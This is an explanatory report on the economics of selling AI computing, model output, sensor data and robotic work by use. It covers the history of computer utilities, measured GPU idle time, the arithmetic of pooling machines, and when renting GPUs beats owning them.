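# Open markets for on-demand AI services: computing, sensing and physical work sold by use, and their economic effects

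## What an open market for AI services is

In an open market for AI services, buyers get what an AI-based product needs, such as computing time, a model's answers, measurements and the work of robots, in the amounts they use and from whichever seller suits them. The usual alternative is for a firm to buy and keep its own chips, sensors and machines. Companies already sell all of these services by use, but not necessarily in an open market, and some of the economic benefits that people expect from pay-per-use depend on whether the market is open.

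### The terms

A component service is a bounded capability that a buyer combines with others to make something. Bounded means that the buyer can state in advance what goes in, what should come out and roughly what it will cost. The buyer can therefore compare two sellers, or replace one with the other, without caring how either does the work. An hour on a rented chip and a photograph of a particular field on a particular day are both component services. Hiring a consultant to "improve the farm" is not, because nobody could say when the job was finished.

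Metered pricing means charging for the amount used instead of for ownership or a fixed subscription. It is older than AI and not specific to computers. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), a paper on running computer systems as markets, gives the example of the first Xerox copier, which was too expensive to sell outright, so Xerox charged for its use. The paper then applies the idea to software. When a program has one purchase price, someone who needs it twice a year pays as much as someone who needs it daily, and the occasional user goes without. With metered pricing, the occasional user starts using the program. The heavy user, who used to pay nothing for each extra use, now pays for every use and gives up the least valuable ones. Miller and Drexler thought the gain from new users would probably outweigh the loss from heavy users cutting back, but they based this on reasoning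 about incentives and had no measurements.

An open market is one that any qualified buyer or seller can enter, with visible prices and practical ways to switch supplier. Qualifying may require a credit check or a pilot's licence, but a seller must not be able to keep rivals out. Visible prices let buyers compare offers before contacting sellers. Customers who are free to leave may still stay because leaving would mean rewriting software, moving data or retraining staff, an expense economists call a switching cost. Metering removes one kind of switching cost, though not the cost of rewriting software. As Miller and Drexler point out, someone who has bought a program outright pays nothing to keep using it but a lump sum to switch to a rival's, whereas a metered customer pays by use either way.

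### One order, four goods

The four kinds of service are GPU-hours, tokens, sensor readings and physical tasks. One order can use all four. Suppose a wheat farmer suspects disease in a large field and would rather spray only the sick patches.

The farmer first buys a satellite image, a sensor reading that the seller might price by the square kilometre. The satellite company can sell the same image again to a neighbour or an insurer, because one buyer's use takes nothing from another's. Economists call such a good non-rival.

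The farmer's software then sends the image to an AI model to find where the crop looks diseased, and the model returns a list of patches with their coordinates. Running a trained model to get output is called inference. The seller charges for both input and output by the token, the small piece of text that language models process, and counts the image as tokens too.

The farmer's bill also covers GPU-hours, though it doesn't list them. Most AI work runs on a type of chip called a GPU, and a GPU-hour is the use of one for an hour. The company that sells the model's answers may rent its GPUs from another company, and the rent then goes into the price of the tokens.

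Last, a contractor's drone sprays the patches. The contractor charges for this physical task by the hectare or by the job. The service is a rival good, meaning it serves one user at a time, since the drone can't spray two fields at once. Somebody also has to drive the drone to the farm, and a windy morning can waste the slot.

The farmer has now used a satellite, a model, a rack of chips and a drone without owning any of them, and has received three invoices. None of the sellers took on the job of making the services work together, so the farmer has to do it. The drone's software has to accept the model's coordinates, and the analysis has to arrive before the disease spreads. If the model marks healthy wheat as sick, the satellite company has still delivered a good image and the contractor has still sprayed the listed patches, and the farmer may have trouble getting money back from anyone.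 A firm may well offer to coordinate the services for a fee, which would be a fifth service to buy.

### Arrangements that look like open markets

Each purchase in the farmer's order could take place in an open market or under an arrangement that only resembles one.

A cloud company that rents out chips publishes an hourly rate, meters the use and accepts nearly anyone with a credit card. But the company sets the rate, and its price list has no competing seller to undercut it. A firm with a superior machine can charge by use without facing much competition. A Xerox executive credited the copier's success to its technical superiority as well as to the charge for use. Several sellers with published prices come closer to an open market, as long as customers can move between them.

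A marketplace owned by one company can be mistaken for an open market because it has many sellers. *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), an article in The Atlantic by an MIT professor of management, describes an imagined computerised stock exchange on which every investor would have a "seat" and nobody would need a broker. A large computing company would take the orders, keep the book, make the market and collect a commission. Greenberger also expected such companies to sell the data that their customers' transactions produced. Thousands of people could trade on this exchange at visible prices, but they would all depend on one firm's commission and rules. Every market needs someone to write its rules, so the distinction between an owned market and an open one is not sharp. It depends on whether buyers and sellers who dislike the owner's terms can trade elsewhere.

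Sharing inside one company can look even more like a market, with bids, clearing prices and a dashboard. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google divides several hundred thousand AI chips among its own teams for training work. Administrators used to set the division every quarter or half-year, and it stayed mostly fixed in between while needs changed. Under the newer system, company-level administrators give each business unit a weight, the unit's administrators give credits to its teams, and an algorithm bids on each team's behalf. About once a minute, the system computes the price at which demand matches supply for each type of chip and allots the chips accordingly. When prices are high, a team can postpone a job or move it to a less crowded site or another generation of chip. Several thousand people use the system daily.

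Google's internal market allocates by price, but nobody outside Google can buy or sell there, and management issues the currency. An administrator can raise a team's priority by giving it more credits, without deciding whose chips to take away. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, by Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, explains that suppliers have a reason to expand what they offer if the currency they earn buys many goods and services. A closed currency gives them that reason only if they have some use for it. Google's credits ration its existing chips but give outsiders no reason to supply more.

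The same limit applies to the scheme in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, where an operator auctions computing quota to its own users at regular intervals, such as weekly. Bidding starts from reserve prices that depend on how busy each pool of machines is, and a team may redesign its job to use more of a resource that is much cheaper than another. Firms have reasons to keep such exchanges internal, chiefly the cost of finding, bargaining with and trusting outsiders, but the prices are still tools for the firm's own planning.

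### Where the idea came from

In a 1961 speech quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011), John McCarthy, then a professor at MIT, said computing might some day be a public utility like the telephone system. Each subscriber would pay only for the capacity used. Certain subscribers might also offer services to others, so the plan included a basic form of market. Time-sharing, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it alone, made the plan plausible.

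Greenberger analyzed the economics of this "computer utility" three years later. A utility cannot store computation, so it must own enough equipment for its busiest hour, and that equipment can cost a great deal per dollar of revenue. It must also pay for the very large programs that run the service. Greenberger concluded that a regulated monopoly might be the best form, and that one or two giant firms would probably come to dominate a private industry. The utility he described was shared and metered, but hardly open.

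The business grew fast for a few years. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* puts the number of "service bureaus", firms that sold computer time and services to other companies, at about 800 in 1966, with combined revenue of $650 million and growth of 40 per cent a year. In the same year, Manley Irwin of the US Federal Communications Commission forecast that data centres would sell computing power to the general public within a decade, somewhat as power companies sell electricity. Telephone charges got in the way, making time-sharing unprofitable once a terminal stood more than about a hundred miles from the computer. So did small computers, which ninety-one new companies brought out between 1968 and 1972, while IBM kept its hold on the large ones. *All About Remote Computing Services*, a trade report from the early 1970s, predicted that sellers of plain "computing power" would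 find it increasingly hard to survive as customers installed their own machines. At MIT, meanwhile, Frankston's *The Computer Utility as a Marketplace for Computer Services* had made McCarthy's hint explicit: unlike the telephone system, which does one job, a computer can support many different services at once, and so can house a market in them.

The first experiments with moving prices were smaller. Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* (1968) described an auction in which the price of computer time rose and fell with demand and more important projects got better access. The auction avoided the swings in use that came with monthly allocations. According to Ygge and Akkermans's *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, the computer was a PDP-1, and users received different sums depending on the importance of their projects and learned over time how to bid. Despite the 1968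 paper's title, the scheme was closer to Google's credits than to a commodity exchange. Research of this kind soon petered out, and Shneidman and colleagues give a plausible reason. The schemes were complicated for what they delivered, and the users of most shared machines cooperated under a single owner, so they could manage without prices.

Miller and Drexler's 1988 sketch starts from the opposite situation, in which programs and machines belong to many people who want different things. Owners of processors and storage charge the programs that use them. Each program charges whatever uses it, perhaps adding a royalty for its author, and the costs are passed on until the end user pays for everything, directly or indirectly. The wheat farmer is in exactly this position. Miller and Drexler also considered the case in which the end user owns the machines. Money then only circulates within the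 system, which takes some computation, and the most this can provide is information that helps coordinate the work. That is a fair description of what Google gets from its credits.

Drexler and Miller called such systems "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace. Their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, describes a scheme in which programs rent storage at auction and lose it if they fail to pay, which clears out unwanted data. They noted that for transactions below a certain size, the overhead of even the simplest accounting exceeds its benefit, and gave this as one reason nobody had yet built an agoric system.

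Drexler returned to services thirty years later, out of concern for AI safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform particular tasks, instead of as a single mind with its own goals. Specialised services can be combined to provide complex ones, and some services only coordinate others. A user can specify what a service should do and leave open how it does it. LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler valued those bounds because a system that has them need not pursue open-ended aims. They also make a service easy to specify, meter and sell. AI has since departed from this picture in one respect, because a single general model can now translate, write code and interpret satellite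 images, so many of these "services" are the same model given different instructions.

### The argument in five premises

Together, these ideas form an argument that open markets in AI services would get more out of expensive equipment, move its cost from users to providers and let more firms compete. The argument has five premises.

1. Equipment that each user owns stands idle much of the time. Owners buy for their busiest day. A farm that sprays on ten days a year leaves its drone in the shed on the other 355. The usual measure is utilisation, the share of a machine's available capacity that does useful work, though people count both "available" and "useful" in different ways.

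2. Sharing lets fewer machines do the same work. This is pooling: one user's quiet hour covers another's busy one. Ten farms that each need a drone for ten days, all on different days, could share one drone for a hundred days. If they all need it in the same ten days, they need ten drones and save nothing. The size of the saving therefore depends on how far the busy times overlap, and on how quickly a machine can move from one user to the next.

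3. Metering turns fixed costs into running costs, so more firms can start. A new firm that rents chips and buys answers by the token pays little until it has customers. The purchase does not vanish, of course. The provider makes it, and carries the risk that the customers never come. There are two claims in this premise, that the cost moves and that the cost was what had kept new firms out, and the first could be true without the second.

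4. Market prices send capacity to its best use. Miller and Drexler explain the mechanism. The price of an input is high when others want it badly, which discourages low-value uses, and a producer who sells for more than the inputs cost has added value without needing to know anything about the rest of the economy. "Best" has a narrow meaning here: the use for which somebody will pay most. Sutherland's auction and Google's marketplace bring payment into line with importance by giving more money to more important projects. In an open market nobody hands out the money, and a rich buyer's whim can outbid a poor buyer's emergency.

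5. Competition passes the savings to buyers. Miller and Drexler expected the knowledge behind a service to spread in time, and rivals to push its price down towards the cost of the computing. Without rivals, or with customers who cannot afford to leave, a provider can pool its machines, cut its costs and keep the difference.

The premises depend on each other to different degrees. If machines are not idle, pooling them saves little, and competition has less to pass on to customers. Only the last premise, about who gets the savings, requires rival sellers and customers who can switch. Without an open market, one large company can still pool machines for thousands of customers and bill each by use, and Google has prices that change by the minute with no outside trade. Good evidence for sharing machines is therefore not evidence for open markets. It could even count against them, because a bigger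 pool has more quiet hours to offset its busy ones, and the biggest firm is likely to have the biggest pool.

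## Idle machines and what sharing them can save

A drone in a farm's shed is plainly idle, but it is harder to tell whether a GPU is. The GPU may be reserved for a job that never started, running a program that does almost nothing, or keeping only a tenth of its circuits busy, and monitoring tools differ on which of these count as use. Published estimates of the share of time GPUs are in use range from 5 to 98 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people measured and whose machines they chose, so premise 1, that equipment stands idle, needs careful checking before it can support premise 2.

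### What counts as busy

The loosest measure is allocation, the share of GPUs currently assigned to a job. Companies and universities usually keep GPUs in clusters of connected machines, where a program called a scheduler assigns them to jobs. *GFS* (2025) studied 10,365 GPUs in one Alibaba cluster in October 2024 and found average allocation below 80 per cent for high-end chips such as the A100 and H800. One cause was fragmentation. If two GPUs are free on one machine and three on another, a job that needs four on the same machine can use none of them.

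A job can also hold a GPU without using it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, analysed a public log of 155,410 Alibaba GPUs over 185 days and found that jobs held nearly all of them while reported utilisation stayed low. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found that in 52.7 per cent of about 40 million records from the same log, the job had a place on a large enough machine but its software never finished downloading, starting and preparing to compute. This figure counts records, and many jobs in the log were short, so it does not show that half of Alibaba's computing time was wasted.

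A stricter test is whether anything is running on the chip. The usual tool for checking this on Nvidia's GPUs is a command called nvidia-smi, which reports "utilisation" as the fraction of time during which at least one program was computing or copying data, however little of the chip the program used. An A100 has 108 compute units that work side by side, and a program that keeps only one of them busy can produce a reading of 100 per cent.

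The strictest common measure of GPU use is the average share of compute units at work, reported as "SM activity" in Nvidia's data-centre monitoring library. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, measured this ten times a second for ten days in autumn 2024 on a cluster of 319 GPUs at Princeton University and found an average of 29 per cent. Half of the single-GPU jobs kept less than 5 per cent of the GPU's units busy.

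Idle chips also draw power, and they draw more if a program stays loaded. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) took readings every second for 31 days from 756 GPUs in another academic cluster. In jobs that lasted two hours or more, the GPUs had no program loaded for 24 per cent of the time and a loaded but nearly inactive program for another 15 per cent. They showed some activity, defined as any reading above 5 per cent, for the remaining 61 per cent. One GPU type, the L40S, drew about 110 watts with an inactive program loaded and about 35 watts when empty. A company that keeps a model ready on a GPU all night pays for that electricity as well as for the chip.

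### Queues beside idle chips

People were queueing for the Princeton GPUs while 71 per cent of the computing capacity went unused. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs requesting one GPU and two days for jobs requesting several. Users reserve whole GPUs for a stated length of time, and nobody else can use the capacity they leave idle. Only about a fifth of their time estimates came within a factor of two of the actual running time, and a third of the jobs reached their time limit.

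*DeepShare* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a university cluster of 219 GPUs, which its managers had divided among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. The groups submitted work in daytime bursts, queued once they had used up their quotas, and left their GPUs idle between bursts. Average compute utilisation over the week was 19.8 per cent. A quota makes each group the owner of some chips for a month, and here it produced the waste that ownership causes according to premise 1.

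University clusters may be less fully used than industrial ones because they serve hundreds of researchers who test, debug and abandon things. A review that Zhang and Liao cite puts typical utilisation in the production clusters of Alibaba, SenseTime, Microsoft and others at 25 to 50 per cent. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found much higher utilisation for some work on a Japanese cluster whose single tenant was developing a medical language model. Training jobs spread over 17 to 32 machines ran at a median utilisation of 98.4 per cent, averaged over each job's GPUs, but small jobs on the same cluster spent most of their time below 20 per cent. A company that trains large models around the clock has far fewer idle hours to share than one that answers irregular requests or runs experiments.

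The lowest figure in circulation for average GPU utilisation is 5 per cent, from the *Kubernetes optimization report* (2026) by Cast AI, a company that sells software for cutting cloud costs. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines. The sample contained 23,000 clusters, according to *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026). Cast AI took its readings before the customers switched on its automation, which makes them a sensible baseline for judging the product. But the customers are a poor sample of all GPU users, because organisations that go to a cost-cutting firm probably have more waste than most. Cast AI also benefits commercially from a low figure. One cluster of 136 GPUs in the sample held steady at 49 per cent.

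A later chart in the report shows GPU utilisation rising from about 100 per cent to between 200 and 300 per cent after programs began to share chips. A chip can't be more than 100 per cent busy, so the chart must use "utilisation" in a different sense from the 5 per cent figure, presumably to mean the number of GPUs that programs ask for divided by the number installed.

The report is more persuasive on why the waste persists. Cast AI's president, Laurent Gil, writes that lead times for GPUs are long and that giving up capacity you may not get back feels riskier than overpaying for it. In January 2026 Amazon's cloud raised the price of reserved blocks of one popular GPU by 15 per cent, citing supply and demand. Firms that hold idle chips for this reason are insuring themselves against a shortage, but their hoarding makes it worse. A rental market that could promise a chip at short notice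 would remove the motive to hoard, but no seller can make that promise cheaply during a shortage.

### The cost of a useful hour

The cost of a useful hour is the hourly price divided by utilisation. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* lists Nvidia's B300 chip at $2.26 an hour for the largest cloud companies, $2.52 for smaller specialist ones and $3.00 at retail. At $3.00, a chip that does useful work half the time costs $6.00 per useful hour. The cost would be $10.34 at Princeton's 29 per cent and $60 at Cast AI's 5 per cent.

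Small differences in price therefore matter less than large differences in use. Going from the retail price to the lowest price saves 25 per cent, while going from 29 to 50 per cent utilisation saves 42 per cent. A firm can use the same division to decide whether to hold a chip or rent one. If holding a chip costs $2.26 for every hour of the year, and renting costs $3.00 an hour only when the firm has work, renting is cheaper for a firm that has work less than about 75 per cent of the time.

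The result depends on how utilisation is measured. A renter who hands a GPU back when a job ends should divide by the share of paid hours in which a job was running. Dividing by SM activity would overstate the waste, because programs have to wait for data and few can keep every unit busy. Estimates of cost per unit of output also rest on an unstated assumption about utilisation. SemiAnalysis calculates that the $2.26 chip, running at 1,779 tokens a second, can run DeepSeek's R1 model for $0.35 per million tokens. That holds only if requests fill every second of the hour. If there were requests only 29 per cent of the time, the cost would be about $1.21.

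### The arithmetic of sharing

To see how much sharing GPUs can save, suppose 100 services each run their own AI model. Each needs 2 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2. A cautious operator provides enough GPUs for the average plus three standard deviations, so that shortages are rare.

Served separately, each service gets 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 GPUs, so the hundred services need 800. On average they use 200, or 25 per cent.

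If all the services share one pool of GPUs, the average need is still 200. If the services are independent, though, one is often quiet while another is busy, so the swings partly cancel. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up across independent services to 100 × 4 = 400, so the standard deviation of the total is 20. The pool needs 200 + 3 × 20 = 260 GPUs and uses 77 per cent of them on average, so the operator can do without 540 GPUs.

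The result depends on independence. Correlation describes how closely two services' needs move together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for exactly in step. For n services with average need μ, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between any two of them, the pool needs

nμ + 3σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

GPUs. The table applies this to the hundred services.

| Arrangement | GPUs needed | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
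| Separate | 800 | 25% |
| Pooled, correlation 0 | 260 | 77% |
| Pooled, correlation 0.1 | 398 | 50% |
| Pooled, correlation 0.5 | 626 | 32% |
| Pooled, correlation 1 | 800 | 25% |

A shared pool needs more GPUs when the services using it tend to be busy at the same time. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to spot in a graph of two services, adds 138 GPUs.

By the same formula, the need per service falls towards μ + 3σ√ρ as the number of services n grows. With independent services it falls towards the average, μ. Ten services need 3.9 GPUs each, a hundred need 2.6 and ten thousand need 2.06. A very large provider then has an advantage over a medium-sized one, but most of the saving comes while the pool is still small. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred services need 6.26 GPUs each, and no pool, however large, needs less than 6.24. There is therefore less reason to worry that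 the biggest firm will have the best pool where customers tend to be busy at the same time, though pooling also saves less for everyone in that case.

The rule of three standard deviations makes the separate arrangement look slightly better than it is. Demand for a single service is lopsided, with many quiet hours and a few very busy ones. The exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average, is a standard model for such demand. Under this model, a lone service with 8 GPUs runs short about 1.8 per cent of the time, while the independent pool with 260 runs short well under half a per cent. The pool would therefore be more reliable as well as cheaper.

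### Everyone busy at once

Demand for real services is correlated, mainly because their users sleep at the same hours. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured requests to AI models that several companies host, and found the fewest between six and eight in the morning and the most between three and four in the afternoon. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), daily and weekly rhythms persisted through a year in which the number of models in use on a given day rose from fewer than 100 to a peak of more than 400. Adding models does not remove the rhythm if the same sort of people use them.

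Li's analysis of the Alibaba log indicates the size of the effect. Li estimated the hourly power draw of each cluster's GPUs and removed the slow trend. Across ten clusters, the variance of the total was 3.07 times the sum of the separate variances. If the clusters were independent, the two would be equal. For ten clusters of equal size, that ratio corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.23. In the example of the hundred services, that correlation gives a pool of roughly 490 GPUs, well above 260 and well below 800. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for single services, because a cluster already averages out the random ups and downs of its many jobs, leaving the movements that the jobs share.

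Time of day and day of the week accounted for only about 15 per cent of the excess variance, and changes in each cluster's capacity for another 20 per cent. Li could not identify the cause of the rest. An operator who plans a pool from the daily cycle alone would therefore miss most of what makes the clusters move together.

Different kinds of work in the same cluster did the opposite. When one kind took more, others took less, and their total varied less than it would have if their demands had been independent. Li attributes this to the scheduler dividing a fixed number of GPUs among them. In other words, the scheduler delayed some jobs that could wait.

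### Waking a sleeping model

The pooling formula assumes that a GPU passes from one user to the next instantly, but a GPU may first have to load a model, just as a drone has to travel between farms. A GPU can run a model only when the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are in the GPU's own memory. Restarting a service that was shut down while idle means reading the weights from disk, often hundreds of gigabytes, and starting the software that runs them. This delay, called a cold start, can last minutes. A service that lends out its idle GPUs must get them back before its next customer gives up.

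Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, measured how much the delay matters at Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company. They selected about 1,000 services that received at most one request every 20 seconds on a reference day and had ten GPUs or fewer. Together these services held about 4,000 Nvidia H20 GPUs. About 3,000 of the GPUs belonged to services that received no real requests in either of the two weeks of the study. Ant's platform kept those services running for later tests or so that engineers could return to an older version. Shi and colleagues excluded them and studied the services on the other 1,100 GPUs over one ordinary week, using the time of every request to the second.

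They then replayed the week in a simulation. After 60 seconds without a request, a service went to sleep and another job used its GPUs until the next request woke the service. Shi and colleagues counted this time as lendable only if fewer than half of the service's requests had to wait for it to wake and at most 0.5 per cent waited longer than 90 seconds.

With a wake-up time of five seconds, the services could lend 38 per cent of GPU-time, equivalent to lending 417 of the 1,100 GPUs full-time. Choosing the best waiting period for each service, instead of using 60 seconds for all of them, raised the share to 46 per cent. With a wake-up time of four minutes, about as long as a cold start, the share fell to 8 per cent even with the best waiting periods.

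The four-minute delay matters so much because most idle stretches were short. Although 59 per cent of the idle GPU-time lay in stretches of more than an hour, the median stretch lasted 62 seconds, and the average GPU had to wake about 99 times a day. Each wake-up makes a customer wait, and with a four-minute delay anyone who arrives in the first two and a half minutes waits more than 90 seconds. Waiting longer before going to sleep helps little. Even when services slept only after five quiet minutes, 69 per cent of them broke the promise.

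How quickly a service needs to wake up depends on the wait it promises customers. Under the rule above, a one-minute wake-up preserved most of the lendable time. When the average wait for a first token could rise by no more than two seconds, services could lend 18 per cent of GPU-time with a one-minute wake-up and 46 per cent with a five-second one. When at most one request in a hundred could wait at all, they could lend only about 15 per cent even with a five-second wake-up, so customers who insist on instant answers pay for idle machines, whoever owns them.

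Shi and colleagues cut the delay by keeping a sleeping model's weights in the server's ordinary memory, so they can return to the GPU quickly. GLM-5.2, a large language model from China, ran across eight GPUs and woke in 2.9 to 4.4 seconds, compared with 244 to 277 seconds for a cold start. In a test with two models on one machine, however, the copies and other saved data took up about 1.5 of the machine's 2 terabytes of memory.

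In that test, a small online service shared eight GPUs with a queue of long jobs for four hours. The GPUs computed for 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the online service alone. Sharing slowed some online requests. About 12 per cent waited more than two seconds for a first token, and the slowest 1 per cent waited more than ten.

The 38 per cent is an upper bound because the simulation assumed that all copies of a service are idle at the same time, that lent GPUs always come in usable groups, and that there is always other work to run on them. The figure also comes from services chosen because few people used them. However, it leaves out the 3,000 GPUs with no customers. Lending those would need no fast wake-up, only a way to stop routine health checks from waking the software.

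### Several models on one chip

Lending GPUs between requests works poorly when requests are long. Alibaba Cloud sells answers from many models, most of which have few users. In one hour of its traffic, 94 per cent of 779 models received 1.35 per cent of the requests but occupied 17.7 per cent of about 30,000 GPUs. According to slides on *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), each of those GPUs received about 0.12 requests a second, while a GPU serving one busy model can handle more than two.

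Suppose that requests to each of M models arrive at random at a rate of λ a second, and that each takes T seconds to answer. The expected number of models with at least one request in progress is then

M(1 − e^(−λT)).

At Alibaba, λ was 0.037 per model, or about one request every 27 seconds, and T was 16.79 seconds. Just over 46 out of 100 models are therefore busy at any moment. A system that frees a GPU only when a request ends needs about 46 GPUs for 100 models, or just over two models per GPU. Those GPUs are still mostly idle, because each can process many requests to the same model at once but here usually has only one.

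Aegaeon, which Xiang and colleagues built, can switch a GPU from one model to another in the middle of an answer. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes the GPU only some tens of milliseconds. Alibaba aims to deliver a token every 100 milliseconds, so the GPU can get ahead of the reader, run a different model briefly and return before the reader notices. Switching took up to 27 seconds with standard software. Xiang and colleagues cut this to under a second by reusing the parts of the software that all models need, keeping weights in ordinary memory and running several transfers at once. In their experiments, up to seven models shared a GPU. With the tightest response targets, however, Aegaeon no longer outperformed a simpler system that keeps two models on each GPU permanently.

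Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 models in its commercial service, cutting the number of GPUs from 1,192 to 213, a saving of 82 per cent. Xiang and colleagues saw no missed response targets in 70 hours of monitoring. This is the largest saving measured in live use among these studies, but the case was favourable. The models received an average of 0.037 requests a second each, or fewer than two in total, and had over a thousand GPUs before the change.

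The utilisation figures from the same deployment don't fully match the reduction in GPUs. A fleet that does the same work with 5.6 times fewer GPUs ought to be about 5.6 times as busy, but Xiang and colleagues report a rise from between 13.3 and 33.9 per cent to 48.1 per cent, which is at most 3.6 times. The earlier figures came from only two instances, the least and the most loaded, so they may not represent the whole fleet. Or many of the 1,192 GPUs may have been spares that Alibaba could have released anyway, in which case only part of the 82 per cent reduction came from the switching.

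### Filling the night

The Chinese company DeepSeek runs a pool of machines for two very popular models, V3 and R1. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the two models occupied an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight GPUs, over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, and 278 at the peak. The average was 82 per cent of the peak, a much flatter pattern than in Ant's long tail of rarely used models, as one would expect when a huge number of users share two models.

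A dedicated fleet of 278 machines would still have had about 9,800 idle GPU-hours that day, worth nearly $20,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for rent. DeepSeek avoids this idle time by moving machines between kinds of work. The Decoder reports that all of them answer users' requests during the busy daytime, and that the company uses the spare ones for research and training at night. The 82 per cent measures allocation to customers, not how much of each chip was in use.

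DeepSeek could keep its machines busy at night because it had work of its own that could wait. A company without such work would have to find outside customers who have some, and model sellers try to attract them with discounts for slow delivery.

### One owner on both sides

Sharing does save machines, but at all three companies the firm's own scheduler allocated them. Ant lent GPUs to its own lower-priority products, Alibaba switched between models on its own servers, and DeepSeek moved GPUs between its own uses. None of them needed an outside price to decide which work had priority. Google's internal marketplace does set prices, but only for its own teams. The companies could also keep the savings. The studies report GPU counts and delays, but not whether customers paid less.

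A single owner can share machines in ways that would be hard to reproduce between firms. In Ant's system, the borrowing job stops accepting new requests before it gives up its memory, and the system saves each unfinished request in a queue before it interrupts the job. The operator can enforce this order because it controls the software at both ends. Alibaba kept the weights of many models in one server's memory, which an outside customer with a secret model might not allow.

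The length of idle periods would also be a problem. A market that sold GPUs by the hour could at most use the idle periods longer than an hour. In Ant's data, these made up about 28 per cent of GPU-time, assuming a five-second wake-up and no promise to the service's own customers. Nobody knows in advance which periods will be long, so an outside borrower would have to bid without knowing how long it could use the machine. It would also have to load its own model onto the owner's machine and leave about three seconds after the owner's next customer arrived.

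## How pay-per-use moves capital costs and risk

Renting a GPU by the hour turns a fixed cost into a running cost for the user. Some users save money this way and others pay more, but in either case someone else owns the machine.

### The rent-or-own rule

The earlier comparison between holding a chip and renting one can be put as a general rule. Let K be the cost of owning a GPU for one calendar hour, busy or not, and let p be the rent for one hour of use. A firm that needs the GPU for a share u of all hours pays K per calendar hour if it owns and p × u if it rents. Owning is therefore cheaper when

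u > K/p.

The cost of a new data centre gives a figure for K. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. The campus holds about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system, each with 72 GPUs, or about 84,000 GPUs. That comes to about $66,500 per GPU for computing equipment and $30,900 for the building and power infrastructure.

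The owner has to recover those sums with interest. If the equipment earns money for five years and the building for twenty, and the interest rate is 7.6 per cent a year, roughly what lenders asked in December 2026 on a large loan secured on GPUs, then equal yearly payments come to $1.88 an hour for the equipment and $0.35 for the building and power infrastructure. Each GPU's share of the campus's electricity is about 2.4 kilowatts, which adds $0.19 an hour at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. K is then about $2.42, before staff, repairs and insurance. This falls between the $2.26 and $2.52 that SemiAnalysis lists for the similar B300 chip.

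At SemiAnalysis' retail rent of $3.00 an hour, K/p is 0.81, so owning is cheaper only for a firm that needs the GPU more than 81 per cent of the time, or about 136 hours a week. A firm that uses one for 40 hours a week would pay an average of $0.71 per calendar hour to rent and $2.42 to own. Few small firms could own one at $2.42, since that is the cost per GPU of buying 84,000 of them.

As rents rise, the level of use at which owning becomes cheaper than renting falls. If the $3.00 rent rose by 15 per cent, as Amazon's price for reserved blocks did, it would reach $3.45 and the threshold would fall to 70 per cent use. If the rent doubled, the threshold would be 40 per cent. If it fell below $2.42, renting would be cheaper on these terms even at full use.

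Many firms should own some GPUs and rent others, because the rule applies to each GPU separately. For example, a firm might need 40 GPUs all the time and another 60 for 30 per cent of the time. Owning all 100 costs $242 an hour, and renting all of them as needed costs an average of $174. Owning the 40 and renting the 60 as needed costs an average of $151.

### Stopping, borrowing and losing value

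A start-up can't be sure how much it will use a GPU next year, or whether it will exist. Suppose a project would keep a GPU busy every hour, which seems a clear case for owning, but has a probability d of ending after the first year. If it survives that year, it runs for all five. The expected share of the GPU's life that the project uses is then

(5 − 4d)/5,

which falls below 81 per cent once d exceeds 24 per cent. With a one-in-four chance of failure, then, the project should rent. The value of being able to stop also depends on what the owner of an unwanted GPU can get for it. If the firm could recover half of its remaining costs by selling or subletting, the chance of failure would have to exceed about 40 per cent before renting was cheaper. Such resale is becoming easier. Compute Exchange, a marketplace for computing capacity, opened a section for older Nvidia GPUs in July 2026, according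 to Kutler (2026), in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*

Renters can also switch to a newer chip when one comes out, but they bear the risk that rents rise. A reserved contract removes that risk for its term, and the new futures contracts on GPU rents should let renters hedge it.

Borrowing costs differ far more between firms than chip prices do. The table below repeats the calculation of K for two interest rates and four useful lives. The higher rate, 16 per cent, is about what investors demanded in December 2026 on unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. A break-even of "none" means owning costs more than the $3.00 rent even if the GPU is busy every hour.

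| Years of useful life | K at 7.6% interest | Break-even use | K at 16% interest | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.46 | none | $4.16 | none |
| 4 | $2.81 | 94% | $3.50 | none |
| 5 | $2.42 | 81% | $3.10 | none |
| 6 | $2.16 | 72% | $2.84 | 95% |

A young firm that can borrow only at 16 per cent, if at all, has almost no reason to own its machines. A provider that borrows at half that rate can charge a margin and still save the firm money. This saving is separate from the gain from pooling machines, and it would exist even if no machine ever stood idle.

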